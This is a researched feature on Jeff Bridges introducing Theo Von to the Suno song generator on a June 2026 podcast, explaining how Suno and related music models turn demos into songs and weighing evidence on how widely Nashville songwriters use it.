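# Jeff Bridges shows Theo Von how to make music with Suno

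## What did Jeff Bridges show Theo Von?

Suno is an online service that generates complete songs, with vocals and instruments, from a typed description or uploaded audio. In June 2026 the American actor and musician Jeff Bridges introduced it to the comedian Theo Von on Von's interview podcast, "This Past Weekend". Bridges called artificial intelligence frightening, played a song he had made with Suno, and told Von that musicians in Nashville, the centre of the American country music business, now use it instead of paying for studio time. Von wondered whether music made that way is worth as much.

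### The exchange

The main written account is TheWrap's *Jeff Bridges Introduces Theo Von to Making AI Music With Suno*, which Stephanie Kaloi wrote for the entertainment news site on 27 June 2026. In her account, Bridges first warned Von that "AI is, it's frightening, man," then called it "very" frightening. He immediately came close to praising it, saying AI is also "an amalgamation of all our wisdom, our soul, our things". He added that he might "fire something else up in a second" to show "what we did".

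Bridges asked whether Von had used Suno before, and Von had not. Bridges first said there is "a drug element to all of this", which might refer to how compelling the tool is to use, or might just be a joke. He then explained that "you can put your demos in and with your melody and your singing". A demo is a recording that shows what a song could sound like. Once Suno has it, he said, "it'll orchestrate it and put on a vocal".

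Bridges then played Von a song he had made with Suno and told him, "All the guys in Nashville are using it now". He said they would otherwise have to go into a studio and pay $10,000, but with Suno "they can do this for nothing, man".

Von replied, "But do you think that holds as much value, though?" and then wondered aloud whether it mattered. Bridges did not really answer. "That's the thing, it's changing," he said. "Everything, it's just changing, man."

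### Was it a live demonstration?

Kaloi writes that Bridges showed exactly how a song "can be hatched in its entirety", but in the quoted passage Bridges only describes a process and plays a finished song. He doesn't type a prompt (the text that tells the generator what to make), upload a recording or wait for a result, though he may have done all of this on the show. "Fire something else up" could mean starting the software, but it could just as easily mean playing another track. The second reading fits better with the rest of the article, because Bridges next plays a song he already had.

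Bridges claims that Suno turns a rough recording of a person singing into a produced one. To judge that claim, a listener needs to hear both recordings, but TheWrap mentions only the produced one. A listener who hears only the finished track can't tell whether the software added production to a melody that was already good or supplied most of what is good about the track.

The article also doesn't give the song's title. Bridges spoke of "what we did", so he probably had a collaborator, but Kaloi names nobody. It is unclear whose voice Von heard. Bridges had talked about putting his own singing in and about the software adding a vocal, so the track could have his voice, a synthetic one, or a mix of both.

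Bridges called AI frightening more than once, but he doesn't say why in any of the published quotations. The obvious possibilities are lost work for musicians, the copying of voices and faces, and the unease of hearing a machine sing with feeling. But he went straight from "frightening" to a contrasting point about "our wisdom, our soul", so it would be a mistake to attribute a particular worry to him from this conversation. He seems to have meant both parts of that sentence, so it would also be wrong to treat him as an enthusiast who added a disclaimer.

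There is reason for caution with all of this because Kaloi's article quotes perhaps a minute of a long podcast. Episodes of *This Past Weekend w/ Theo Von* listed on Apple Podcasts in early 2026 ran from an hour and a quarter to more than three hours. The show's notes for the Bridges episode, on Apple's *Jeff Bridges* page, give its subjects as spirituality in the modern world, how Bridges stays creative and what he has learned about love. They don't list Suno as a subject, though it would fit under how he stays creative.

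The same notes give no episode number or date. Audible's *Biography Flash Theo Von Interviews Jeff Bridges and Sparks Data Center Debate* gives the number as 665, but it is an apparently machine-written bulletin that cites YouTube listings, so it is weak evidence on its own. StationLM's catalogue of the show, *This Past Weekend w/ Theo Von*, lists number 649 on 31 March 2026 and number 658 on 15 May, or one episode every five days. At that pace, number 665 would have come out around 19 June. That date fits the sponsor messages in the episode notes, which advertise a Netflix film as arriving on 26 June. The episode therefore most likely came out in the second half of June, some days before Kaloi wrote about it.

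Neither the episode notes nor Kaloi's article discloses any commercial tie between Suno and either man. The notes list seven sponsors, including one AI company, Perplexity, but not Suno. Bridges could still have had an arrangement with Suno, but there is no positive reason to suspect one.

### The two men

The slogan of Von's show is "What happened this past weekend. And sometimes what happened on other days." Within a few weeks in early 2026, Von interviewed Senator Bernie Sanders, the health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and the actor Jason Momoa. Donald Trump has also been a guest, in an episode analysed by Sounding Out!, a blog about sound and culture. The show's mailing address is in Nashville, and Von did not dispute Bridges's account of what "all the guys" in the city were doing, at least in the published excerpt.

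Bridges, born in Los Angeles in 1949, is far better known for acting than for music, but he has long made music too. Apple's biography lists seven Academy Award nominations and one win, as best actor, for playing an alcoholic singer in "Crazy Heart". He nearly turned down the part. He told the radio host Kyle Meredith in Louisville Public Media's *Jeff Bridges* (2025) that he loved the script, but its lack of songs was a problem for him. Later he ran into the record producer T-Bone Burnett on the street, who told him the music was the easy part and offered to do the film if Bridges would.

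Apple credits Bridges with three albums, one of which, "Jeff Bridges", reached number five on the Top Rock Albums chart. The album count looks out of date, since Earwolf's *Jeff Bridges* (2024), the notes to his appearance on Conan O'Brien's podcast, adds a five-volume series called "Emergent Behavior". He also performs with a band, The Abiders.

Bridges's oldest recordings are the most relevant to the Suno conversation. In 1977 he and a friend held Wednesday night jam sessions whose one rule was that nobody could bring anything already written. Bridges then went home and wrote songs from whatever came up. The results sat on cassettes for almost half a century until the label Light in the Attic released them in 2025 as "Slow Magic, 1977–1978". Bridges told Louisville Public Media that he had thought of the tape as "this rough thing, filled with clams" (wrong notes). Talkhouse's *Transmissions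 :: Jeff Bridges* (2025) likened the record to eavesdropping on a Hollywood party where the players seem to be blowing off steam more than making a proper album.

Bridges has long made the kind of rough recordings that Suno accepts as raw material. Nothing in the article indicates that the song he played for Von began on one of those cassettes. According to Meredith, the label fell in love with the tapes' imperfections, which complicates the idea that a rough recording is only a step toward a polished one.

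Bridges told Meredith that in acting, music and painting alike, the job is to "get out of the way and let this thing come through you". This unusual view of where songs come from may explain why the word "amalgamation" came to him so easily. Someone who already thinks his material comes from elsewhere may find a song generator less alien than a writer who regards every line as his own property would. This is speculation about his state of mind, but it fits the way he spoke to Von.

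His other remarks on AI concern his face. On the podcast "Happy Sad Confused", host Josh Horowitz suggested that probably nobody in the business had been scanned more than Bridges, and asked if it scared him that someone could recreate him in 150 years. According to Cracked's *Jeff Bridges Hated How ‘Tron*, Bridges treated this as the new reality, in which producers will be leasing his image whenever he takes an acting job. He did complain about the quality of the work in "Tron: Legacy" (2010). The filmmakers scanned him to make a digitally younger version of his face, and he thought it looked more like the comedian Bill Maher. He has clearly thought about machines that imitate people, and leasing an image implies a contract and a payment, but he raised neither subject in the passage about Suno.

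### Suno, demos and how much the machine does

Suno does not see its service mainly as a tool for professionals. In Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, an interview on the venture capital firm's podcast, Suno's founder and chief executive argues that making the song is itself the entertainment, and that the nearest comparison is gaming rather than Spotify. Nearly everyone on an ordinary streaming service only listens, but according to Sequoia's introduction, 90% of the people who use Suno on a given day make something.

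The song Bridges played for Von in June came from an older version of Suno. In September 2026 the company launched three new v6 models, including a free one called v6-mini, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). They are the first models Suno developed under its partnerships with Warner Music Group (which had earlier sued it), BMG and Believe. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Axios that the new models are faster and produce higher-quality output, and that Suno still blocks users from directly asking for a song in the likeness of a known artist.

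Bridges's explanation relied on the word "demo". A songwriter who does not perform needs a way to let others hear what a song could be, and words and chords on paper convey that poorly. So the songwriter records a version, or pays others to, and sends it to an artist, a producer or a publisher rather than releasing it to the public. If the demo succeeds, someone records the song again properly, and the demo has no further use.

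Fortune (2026) described how Suno can fit into that arrangement. Samuel Smith, a singer-songwriter in London, learned in 2020 that he had Parkinson's disease, which has since taken away most of his ability to play guitar. For "Horizon", an instrumental on his second album, he hummed rough melodies into his phone and uploaded them to Suno and a competing generator, Udio, which returned full arrangements. He gave these to the musicians who recorded the piece, in place of a guitar demo he could no longer play, so that they could hear what he had in mind. He did not mix the generated audio into the finished track.

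Even an experienced musician can mistake a Suno demo for a human recording. In *Suno Demos*, part of his long-running newsletter on the music business, Bob Lefsetz (2026) retells a story from the Nashville guitarist Kenny Greenberg. Greenberg was in the studio with the country star Kenny Chesney, who played a demo and said he wanted to record the song and copy the sound of one instrument exactly. Greenberg had to tell him that Suno had made the demo. The anecdote is second-hand, but in it a generated demo made an experienced listener want to record the song, as a demo is meant to, and he had apparently not noticed anything odd.

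Songs like these are AI-assisted, meaning a person supplied part of the words, melody or performance and a model supplied the rest. In a fully generated song, the model produces all the music and vocals, and the person contributes only a prompt. The same website can produce both kinds, and a stranger usually can't tell them apart by ear. How much the person contributes also varies widely. Someone who types in a complete set of lyrics has contributed much more than someone who types "sad country song about a truck".

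TheWrap and Bridges described different uses of Suno. TheWrap's article introduces it as a platform "used to create full songs from prompts", which is full generation. Bridges talked about putting in your demo, your melody and your singing, which is assistance. His remark about Nashville only makes sense for the second use, since a professional songwriter who goes into a studio to make a demo already has a song. If the track Bridges played began the way he described, it was AI-assisted, and how much of it was still his depends on what the software does with a recording.

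## How does Suno turn a rough demo into a produced song?

The roughest kind of demo is a work tape, often one voice and one guitar recorded on a phone. A songwriter who gave one to Suno in June 2026 would normally have used version 5.5, which Suno released on 26 March, according to *Introducing v5.5* (2026). Music Business Worldwide reported in *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026) that Suno retired its older models in September, when v6 arrived. Bridges may have made his song earlier, on a version before 5.5.

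### From work tape to download

The songwriter clicks an upload button next to the Create button, then records on the spot or adds an existing file. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, announced uploads in *Audio Inputs* (2024), at first only for paying users. The free plan now accepts up to 60 seconds of audio and the paid plans up to eight minutes, enough for a whole song, according to Suno's *How to Use*. Suno also runs each upload through Audible Magic, a service that identifies existing recordings, under a partnership it announced in *Ensuring Content Integrity*.

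The feature closest to what Bridges described is Cover, which changes a song's style but keeps its melody. According to Suno's *What is a Cover?*, the user finds the recording in the library, chooses "Cover Song" from a menu, types a new style and presses Create. For a work tape, the style might be "slow country ballad, pedal steel, brushed drums, female vocal". Suno carries the lyrics over automatically, and *Introducing Covers* recommends leaving them alone on the first attempt. One Suno help page lists Cover among the things a free user can do with an upload, but another restricts the feature to subscribers.

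Suno then generates two versions, and the songwriter picks one or tries again. The company warns that a good result may take several attempts. According to Music Business Worldwide, Suno also treats signals about which version is preferred as evidence of what people like in a song.

Version 5.5 added Voices, which lets users record or upload their own singing and have Suno imitate that voice on a generated song. Suno's *What's New in v5.5* pitches this to singers as a way to demo new songs without setting up a microphone. Subscribers can also tune a personal version of the model by uploading at least six of their own tracks, which would suit someone with many old recordings.

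Subscribers on the top plan can edit songs in Suno Studio. Contrary Research, which profiles technology companies for investors, describes it as a cross between ordinary recording software and a generator. A user can split a Suno song into stems (separate tracks for the vocals and instruments), move them around on a timeline and generate new parts. A simpler tool, Remaster, makes subtle variations of a clip. The user then downloads the finished song, though by September 2026 Suno had capped how many songs a subscriber could download each month.

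### What Suno has said about its models

Suno has published no technical report on how its song models work. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) lists the models' architecture as undisclosed. The fullest account is Shulman's interview with Sequoia Capital, which starts from raw sound.

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Shulman's figure is 48,000 samples a second, so a three-minute song contains 8.64 million per channel. His team deliberately ignored music theory. He said that Western music has twelve tones, and that a model given that fact would produce only those twelve. Suno's models therefore have no built-in category for a note, a voice or a guitar, and treat everything in the mix as sound.

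The founders first calculated that generating good music would require computing power and model sizes a couple of orders of magnitude beyond their reach, so they began by building software to analyse audio instead. According to Shulman, the arithmetic was right, but they then found a way to "compress audio really, really efficiently". He also said the models are fairly small, which helps them return a song quickly.

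He did not explain the compression. Researchers outside Suno have published several compression methods, which are the best available guide to what probably happens to a work tape.

### From sound to tokens

The standard tool is a neural codec, a pair of networks trained together on real recordings. The encoder compresses the sound into a code, and the decoder rebuilds the sound from it. In many systems the code is a series of audio tokens, whole numbers that each stand for part of a short slice of sound.

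MusicGen, an instrumental generator from Meta, is a convenient example because *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023) gives all the figures. Its codec takes single-channel sound at 32,000 samples a second, cuts it into frames of 640 samples, and describes each frame with four tokens. That makes 50 frames, or 200 tokens, a second. A three-minute song would have 9,000 frames and 36,000 tokens, instead of 5.76 million samples.

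Each token is an entry number in a table of 2,048 sound patterns. The encoder finds the pattern in the first table that is closest to the frame, subtracts it, and repeats the process on the remainder with three more tables. This is like rounding a price to the nearest hundred dollars, then correcting it to the nearest ten dollars, one dollar and ten cents. The four tables hold only 8,192 patterns in total, but choosing one from each allows about 17.6 trillion combinations. The first token matters most, and Modrzejewski and colleagues note that dropping the last corrections leaves a coarser but still recognisable sound.

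### Predicting a song piece by piece

Once music is a sequence of tokens, a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, can continue it in much the way a chatbot continues a sentence. For each position it calculates a probability for every possible token, given the prompt and all the tokens so far. The probability of a whole song is the product of these steps:

p(song | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | token 1, prompt) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2, prompt) × …

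To generate a song, the software repeatedly draws a token according to the probabilities and adds it to the sequence. MusicGen draws from the 250 most likely tokens. The decoder then turns the finished sequence into sound. Because the draws are random, the same prompt gives a different song each time. If Suno works similarly, this is how it can offer two versions of each song, and why trying again is often worthwhile.

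Generating 36,000 tokens one at a time takes 36,000 steps. Copet and colleagues cut this to about 9,000 by predicting four tokens per step, slightly delaying the later tokens of each frame so that the model can base them on the earlier ones. In a listening test on a scale of 1 to 100, this method scored 79.69 for overall quality, compared with 79.71 for predicting one token at a time. Predicting all four tokens of a frame at once, with no delay, scored only 72.21.

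On its own, the style prompt has too little influence on the music. During training, the MusicGen team removed the description from a fifth of the examples, so the model learned to predict music both with and without one. When generating music, the software makes both predictions and multiplies the difference between them, by three in MusicGen's case. This gives a phrase such as "pedal steel" more influence on the result.

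Singing is harder to generate than instrumental music because the words have to stay intelligible and in order for several minutes. *YuE* (2025) introduced an open model that generates songs of up to five minutes from lyrics. The paper reports that when a single token per frame represented both the voice and the band, the band drowned out the words in dense genres such as metal. The YuE team solved this by predicting two tokens per frame, one for the voice and one for the accompaniment.

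The model also followed the lyrics less closely as a song went on. The problem began after about 3,000 tokens, and past 6,000 the model stopped following the lyrics altogether. A three-minute song has 18,000 tokens in this first stage, because YuE uses 100 for each second of music. To address this, the team cut its training songs into sections, 14 on average, and repeated the relevant lyrics at the start of each one.

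YuE separates voice from band, whereas Shulman describes a model that isn't given such categories. Suno probably still predicts tokens, though. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that the company chose autoregression, which means generating a sequence one piece at a time from the pieces before it. In 2023 Suno also released Bark, an open speech and sound generator that uses transformers to predict codec tokens. *SongSong* (2026), a paper on setting classical Chinese poems to music, likens Suno's structure to that of VALL-E, a speech generator of the same family. That comparison is an inference from outside the company, and Bark is too old to establish how version 5.5 worked.

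### Diffusion, the other main method

A diffusion model produces the whole piece at once and refines it. Its developers take a compressed recording, mix in random noise, and train a network to predict the noise:

noisy version = a × clean music + b × noise

They repeat this at every noise level, from a faint hiss to pure static. To make a new song, the software starts from static and removes the predicted noise in steps, each guided by the prompt and lyrics. In flow matching, a closely related method, the network instead predicts the direction from noise to music. With both methods, a longer song takes the same number of steps, but each step takes more computation.

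*ACE-Step* (2025) introduced an open song generator of this kind and acknowledged that it needed to follow styles and lyrics more closely. Its successor, described in *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026), compresses each second of stereo sound from 96,000 numbers (48,000 samples in each of two channels) to 1,600 (25 frames of 64 numbers), a 60-fold reduction. The paper calls this 1,920-fold compression, which counts only the reduction from 48,000 samples to 25 frames. The new model also generates songs in eight steps instead of 50, which lets it produce a four-minute track in about one second on a data-centre chip.

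Shulman rejected diffusion because he wanted full songs that told a story, and when Suno started, most music generators made crisp clips of only 10 or 12 seconds. The resulting sound was poor, and he admitted that anyone could recognise a Suno track within a second because it sounded "like crap". His reason is much weaker now that ACE-Step 1.5 can generate up to ten minutes of music. Modrzejewski and colleagues cite only one comparison of the two methods that kept the data and network design the same, and it found neither method better overall.

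Many recent systems combine a language model, which first plans the song as a short series of tokens, with a diffusion model, which then fills in the sound. In ACE-Step 1.5, the planner writes out tempo, key, length and structure before any audio exists. A weakness of this design is that the diffusion model learns from clean plans taken from real songs but then has to work from the planner's imperfect ones. Suno has not said whether version 5.5 was still purely autoregressive.

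### Keeping the melody and changing everything else

So far the only input has been text. To make a cover of a work tape, the system has to keep the tune while replacing the voice, the guitar and the sound of the room.

MusicGen follows a recording's melody using a chromagram, a chart of how much energy the recording has at each moment in each of the twelve pitch classes (all the Cs count as one class, for example). When Copet and colleagues gave the model the full chart, it often reconstructed the original recording, so they kept only the strongest pitch class at each moment, about eight times a second. This outline contains no words, no octave and almost nothing about the singer, so those have to come from the text prompt and the model's training.

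In a test of the method on 40 ten-second samples, at least five paid raters per sample heard a reference piece and scored how well the generated melody matched it, from 1 to 100. The average was 72.87 with the outline, against 61.89 when the same model had only text. An automatic comparison of 1,000 files showed a larger gap, with similarity rising from 0.10 to 0.66. The raters were evidently generous, since they gave almost 62 to music generated without the tune. The outline clearly works, but a score of 73 is far from a guarantee that a songwriter's melody will survive intact. The music also fitted its text description slightly less well with the outline, scoring 80.28 against 82.50 without it.

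Shulman's objection to building in twelve tones suggests that Suno uses something other than a chromagram. ACE-Step 1.5 has an alternative that would suit his approach better, which compresses the uploaded song into five codes a second. Each code takes one of about 64,000 values that the system learned from audio. The codes keep the basic melody and rhythm, and the diffusion model generates new sound to fit them. A separate part of the system handles timbre, which is what makes one voice or instrument sound different from another.

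Very little of the recording is needed to steer the new version:

| What the system uses | Values per second | Values in three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Sound wave, one channel | 48,000 | 8,640,000 |
| MusicGen's audio tokens | 200 | 36,000 |
| MusicGen's melody outline | about 8 | about 1,400 |
| ACE-Step 1.5's song skeleton | 5 | 900 |

YuE places the tokens of a 20 to 40 second reference clip before the new song, so the clip influences what the model generates. It could turn a Japanese city pop track into an English version with the same singer, or into an English rap by a man. But when the team introduced reference clips early in training, the model learned to copy them instead of composing. Further training without the clips did not fix this, so the team held them back until the last phase.

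MusicGen and YuE encountered the same problem in different ways. A model loses the tune if it gets too little of the demo, and copies the demo if it gets too much. When Suno announced Covers, it warned that the feature might sometimes return the original clip without adapting it to the new style. That looks like the same copying problem, though Suno did not give a cause.

Several systems from 2026 use an explicit melody as a step between the songwriter's input and the audio. *MIDI-Informed Singing Accompaniment Generation in a Compositional Song Pipeline* (2026) describes one that works from a notated vocal melody, chords and song structure. Qwen-Music writes out a melody before it generates the song, and can take that melody from an existing recording to make a cover. YuE2, released in September, produces a score that the user can edit, according to Modrzejewski and colleagues. A songwriter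 could correct a wrong note in such a score instead of regenerating the song in the hope of fixing it.

### How good are the results?

In January 2025, the YuE team ran the most detailed published listening test. Forty researchers, including 12 specialists in speech or music AI and seven trained musicians, compared pairs of songs without knowing which system had made them. Each system produced 42 full-length songs from English prompts. YuE matched two commercial services, Udio and Tiangong, and beat a third, Hailuo. Suno's version 4 beat every other system on all six musical qualities tested, from vocal sound to song structure, and on all five measures of how well a system followed instructions. The result is good evidence that Suno led at the time, because none of the evaluators had worked on training YuE and its developers had little reason to favor a competitor.

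Open systems have since come closer. Gong and colleagues also had people compare pairs of songs blind, made from the same prompts and lyrics, and ACE-Step 1.5 ranked between Suno's versions 4.5 and 5. SongEval, an automatic judge, scored it equal to version 5 on coherence, at 4.72, and slightly higher on four other qualities. On the ACE-Step developers' automatic measures, version 5 scored higher for following style (46.8 against 39.1) and lyrics (34.2 against 26.3). Where the automatic scores and the human ranking disagree, the human ranking deserves more weight. Qwen-Music's developers report that it matched the strongest commercial systems in blind tests with experts.

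Suno scored higher than the system that works from written notes on all five SongEval qualities, but it made more errors in pronouncing lyrics. There may be a trade-off between musical quality and accurate lyrics. In a listening test for *SongCraft* (2026), which used 50 sets of lyrics and descriptions, listeners preferred the melodies of a version of ACE-Step that generated 90 seconds at a time to those of a 30-second version, but found the 90-second version's words less accurate.

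The YuE and ACE-Step 1.5 evaluators judged whether a song was good and followed its instructions, but not whether it preserved an existing melody. That matters for Bridges's claim, and it is what a songwriter with a work tape would most want to know. MusicGen's raters did judge this, but on ten-second instrumental clips, and MusicGen is now an old system. Suno's users have to judge by ear how faithful its Cover feature is to a full song.

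Shulman also told Sequoia Capital that listeners in preference tests may favour one new model by 10% and another by 15%, but that these results do little to predict which one users will take to. He said Suno is "very good at country", the style Nashville songwriters need, and at pop, and suggested that this is because some genres are more formulaic than others.

### What the songwriter still decides

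The songwriter has the most control over the lyrics. If someone types only an idea, such as a road trip, Suno uses language models to write the lyrics, but a person who already has lyrics can supply every line. The songwriter has less control over the melody, which Suno may change, and less still over the arrangement and performance. They can request brushed drums, but the model determines what the drummer plays, where the fills go and how loud the drums are in the mix. It also determines how the singer phrases a line, when the steel guitar answers the voice and how the song builds towards the last chorus. In a recording session, a producer and the players would make those choices, and the songwriter could ask the guitarist to leave out one note. With Suno, the songwriter usually generates another version or replaces the whole part in Studio.

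Small details of a performance are the most likely to disappear. MusicGen measures melody over windows of about half a second, and Copet and colleagues say that a window this large prevents the model from recovering fine timing. A singer's deliberately late entrance on a word could be lost. Bridges's "clams" could be lost too, if they were short enough, along with some of the character that his record label liked in the old cassettes. Suno's system may use richer codes, which would keep more of this detail.

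ACE-Step 1.5 can either keep a single uploaded track and build an arrangement around it, or replace the recording with a cover in which all of the sound is new. Bridges spoke of Suno putting on a vocal, which fits a cover better. If he made the song he played for Von that way, the tune and words could be entirely his, while the model produced every sound on the track, including any voice that resembled his own.

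## Are "all the guys in Nashville" using it?

Nashville suits Suno because many of its songs are written by people who will never perform them. Each day the city's songwriters hold hundreds of writing sessions, often with co-writers, and try to finish each one with a demo. They pitch the demo to a music publisher, which manages songwriters' compositions and collects their income. The publisher shares it with record labels and managers, who may play it for an artist. If the artist records ("cuts") the song, it still needs luck to become a hit. The journalist Charlie Harding described this process for The Verge in *The future of country music is here, and it's AI* (2025).

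Writers need a lot of songs because most pitches fail. Maggie Reaves, who is signed to two publishers, told Harding she writes about 200 a year. Jon Sherwood, who wrote a hit for Bailey Zimmerman and Luke Combs, said two years was the fastest he had seen a song get from the writing session to country radio. Most songs that writers demoed with Suno in late 2025 would not be on the radio yet, so today's charts are a poor test of what Bridges said.

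At the lowest level of this market, anyone willing to queue can pitch. RealClearBooks' *A.I. Panic Hits Music City* (2026) is a part-time musician's first-hand account of a pitch night at the Nashville Songwriters Association. The musician was number 49 in a line of about a hundred, and only the first 50 got to play a song. A publisher's representative listened to the first 90 seconds of each and would accept perhaps half a dozen for a possible second hearing. Writers had only a verse and a chorus to impress her, which is an obvious reason to want a good band and singer on the recording.

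About a dozen songs in, the audience heard a track with superb playing and singing but a weak melody and weak lyrics. A man behind the writer muttered that he had known within about ten seconds it was Suno. More such tracks followed, and the audience identified them by ear, though the article doesn't say how many there were. The writer then went home, uploaded a rough demo to Suno, combined the two best versions, and replaced the synthetic singer with a new vocal.

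### The witnesses

Harding's article has the widest range of testimony. He spoke to musicians, writers and a dozen anonymous insiders, and concluded that Nashville "has become an AI town". He says few professionals had tried these tools by the start of 2024, and that writers and producers took them up mainly in the six months before the article appeared in December 2025.

Harding's best-documented case is a song called "Hold On To You", by Patrick Irwin, Sam Fink and Duane Deerweater. One of the three uploaded a voice memo of guitar and vocals and typed a short description of 1990s-style country. Thirty seconds later they had two fully produced demos. Harding published the memo alongside Suno's version so readers could compare them, which TheWrap's readers couldn't do with Bridges's song.

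Reaves had one day to write a song for a major artist. She put it through Suno, and her publisher told her it was going straight to the singer. Jacob Durrett, a producer at the Nashville company Big Loud, uses Suno to hear half-finished ideas in other styles. The publisher Eric Olson encourages his writers to use it, and other publishers run forgotten songs from their catalogues through it. The songwriter Kalen Nash has used it to turn diary entries into full songs. But Harding found that professionals generally leave the production of the demo to Suno and still write their own words and melodies, because they find its lyrics full of clichés.

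Harding's strongest claim about Suno's spread comes from Trannie Anderson, who doesn't use it. Anderson, who has written for Lainey Wilson and Reba McEntire, called the technology ubiquitous, "from entry-level songwriters to the top dogs". She also objects that AI was trained on her songs without her being paid. That grievance may lead her to overstate how common the technology is, but she does work in the writing rooms she was describing. Harding may also have had reason to overstate the trend he was reporting, and no label or major publisher would comment.

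Three of the ten writers, producers and publishers he names as sources say they avoid the tool: Anderson, Sherwood and Ian Fitchuk, who produced Kacey Musgraves's album "Golden Hour". A reporter writing about Suno looks for people who use it, so seven out of ten can't be taken as the rate across the city. The three who avoid it are more telling, because he found them even though he had reason to look for users.

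Kenny Greenberg, the guitarist who told Kenny Chesney that a demo he liked had come from Suno, has been in Nashville since the 1970s. In January 2026 he told Lefsetz that publishers used to give out deals more freely and pay for a band to record demos. With that money gone, he said, many people in the city make their demos with Suno. Greenberg doesn't seem alarmed, though as a working guitarist he might have reason to exaggerate the threat. He finds some of the sounds cheesy, misses the demo budgets and thinks AI is a tool that is here to stay. That makes him fairly credible, but "many" is only his impression, as reported by Lefsetz.

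Lefsetz's other source that month was Jack Tempchin, who wrote "Peaceful Easy Feeling" and co-wrote "Already Gone", both of which the Eagles recorded. He belongs to the Southern California scene, so his account is better evidence of Suno's appeal to veteran songwriters than of its use in Nashville. He also went beyond making demos, and Suno performs songs he wrote on his album "The Magic Mirror". He sang them into the app, usually unaccompanied, and often typed no style. For one he typed only "swing" and got a big-band arrangement. For another he asked for 1960s acid rock and sang the wah-wah guitar parts himself. He had good reason to be enthusiastic, because he was promoting the album when he wrote to Lefsetz, and one of its songs had been chosen for a Suno contest in which, he said, more than 4,000 people remixed it.

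The most direct account came in July 2026 from Joe Nichols, a country singer with three decades in the business. In Saving Country Music's *Joe Nichols Reveals How Nashville Is Using New AI Tools*, he says he has seen singers tell interviewers they don't use AI or Suno, and that he knows "for a fact" they are lying. He doesn't name them, and he quickly softens the charge by adding that some may define AI narrowly and that "whether they know it or not is sometimes another story".

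Nichols's account of his own record is more useful, because it shows a known singer commercially releasing a song that was sent to him as a Suno demo. Brett Warren, Jason Sellers and Lance Miller wrote "Say La V" as a joke, without AI, and used Suno to make the demo. Nichols sent it back as "too pop" but kept humming the tune for some time, then recorded a more country version, which came out on 17 July.

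Nichols also puts his own songs into Suno to see whether, for example, one he hears as bluesy gospel comes out as bluegrass. He told his interviewer he doesn't want Suno to build anything for him, and Piner (2026), in *They're Lying Through Their Teeth*, reports his promise that the voice fans hear will always be his. He was talking about a new single, and a singer who admits to using Suno looks better if everyone else uses it too. That is a reason to discount his accusation against unnamed colleagues, but it gives little reason to doubt his account of "Say La V", which he had little to gain by inventing.

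Country star Luke Bryan appears to contradict him. In September 2026, the day before his album "Signs" came out, Bryan complained that people were spreading a "fake narrative" about artists and writers using AI. Gawley (2026), in *Luke Bryan Denies "Frustrating" Allegation That He Uses AI to Write Songs*, quotes him as saying there was no AI in the songs he personally wrote. But he could not say the same for the album's many other writers, some of whom he barely knows. He also said outside writers had pitched him songs in an AI copy of his voice so that he could hear how he would sound.

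Bryan's denial covers his own writing, and his account of the pitches he receives supports Bridges's claim. Harding had already heard of writers sending such demos to Dustin Lynch and Jelly Roll, and Lynch's manager confirmed it. Bryan needs fans to believe his songs are his, but he gained nothing by volunteering that he couldn't vouch for some of them.

### The people who refuse

Some musicians in Nashville don't want to use Suno. The country singer and guitarist Vince Gill told a podcast in October that he is "not crazy" about AI. He still writes by working up snippets of words and melody himself, according to *Vince Gill Fears AI Could Steal the One Thing That Makes Him Unique* (Gawley, 2026). But he too thinks the demos people now make are "probably AI generated or Suno". The "probably" suggests he was inferring this from the work his fellow musicians have lost, not from a count of demos.

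A.B. Eastwood, a producer and songwriter from Nashville who also works in Los Angeles, offers better evidence against Bridges's claim. In Nashville Scene's *Making Room for Home Studios*, he describes a session in autumn 2025 when his co-producer suggested running an unfinished song through Suno to hear it as 1990s R&B. Eastwood was shocked and said it "felt like cheating". He had seen people use AI to decorate a nearly finished track, but never in the middle of writing. If everyone in Nashville had been using Suno that way in sessions by then, a working producer would have seen it sooner. But he could easily have missed what Harding describes, a writer feeding a voice memo into Suno at home.

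Other opponents have organised. Humanable, a company that Lili McGrady and Tim Wipperman launched in 2024, certifies songs as human-made. Writers prove their identity and sign an affidavit for each song, stating that they created it without generative AI and that, to the best of their knowledge, their co-writers didn't use it either. The Nashville Songwriters Association, which hosted the pitch night with the Suno tracks, has lobbied Congress for stricter rules on AI, according to Backstage Country's *Nashville Songwriters Urge Capitol Hill for Stricter AI Regulation* (2026). The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell has sued Suno, according to Saunders's *BONUS TRACKS* (2026).

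### What the surveys measure

Several surveys from 2025 and 2026 put numbers on musicians' use of AI, but none gives a separate figure for Nashville or for people who write songs for other artists. Most also come from companies with something to sell:

- Moises and Water & Music's *Tools, Not Tricks* (2026) found about 80% of its respondents among the users and followers of Moises, a maker of AI tools for musicians.
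- LANDR's *How Musicians Really Use AI* (2025) covers the community around LANDR, which sells AI mastering.
- *Music Producers & AI 2025* (2025) comes from Tracklib, a platform for licensing samples of existing music, which recruited producers from its social media following.
- Inglis (2026), in *AI & Music Tech In 2026*, reports a survey that the magazine Sound On Sound ran for Sonarworks, which had recently launched a virtual AI vocalist. More than 70% of respondents were professionals with over a decade's experience.

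Berklee College of Music commissioned a fifth study, with support from Adobe. It included musicians, video creators, marketers and music supervisors, but Radio Facts' *Berklee Study Examines the Growing Role of Video and AI in Music* (2026) gives results for the musicians alone. The researchers recruited paid participants through online groups and research platforms, so the sample doesn't depend on one company's customers.

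| Survey | Respondents | Any use of AI | Generating songs or backing | Lyrics and ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moises and Water & Music | 1,525 musicians, Nov–Dec 2025 | 67% in the past 12 months | Full songs from a prompt 16%, backing tracks 27% | Lyrics 15%, melody or chords 19% |
| LANDR | 1,241 music makers, Sept–Oct 2025 | 87% somewhere in their work | 29% use song generators, especially for parts | No separate figure |
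| *Music Producers & AI 2025* | 1,734 producers, Oct 2025 | 32% currently | Full songs about 2% | Elements of songs about 10% |
| Inglis | Almost 1,200 music creators, published Feb 2026 | About 20% regularly, about 50% occasionally | No separate figure | No separate figure |
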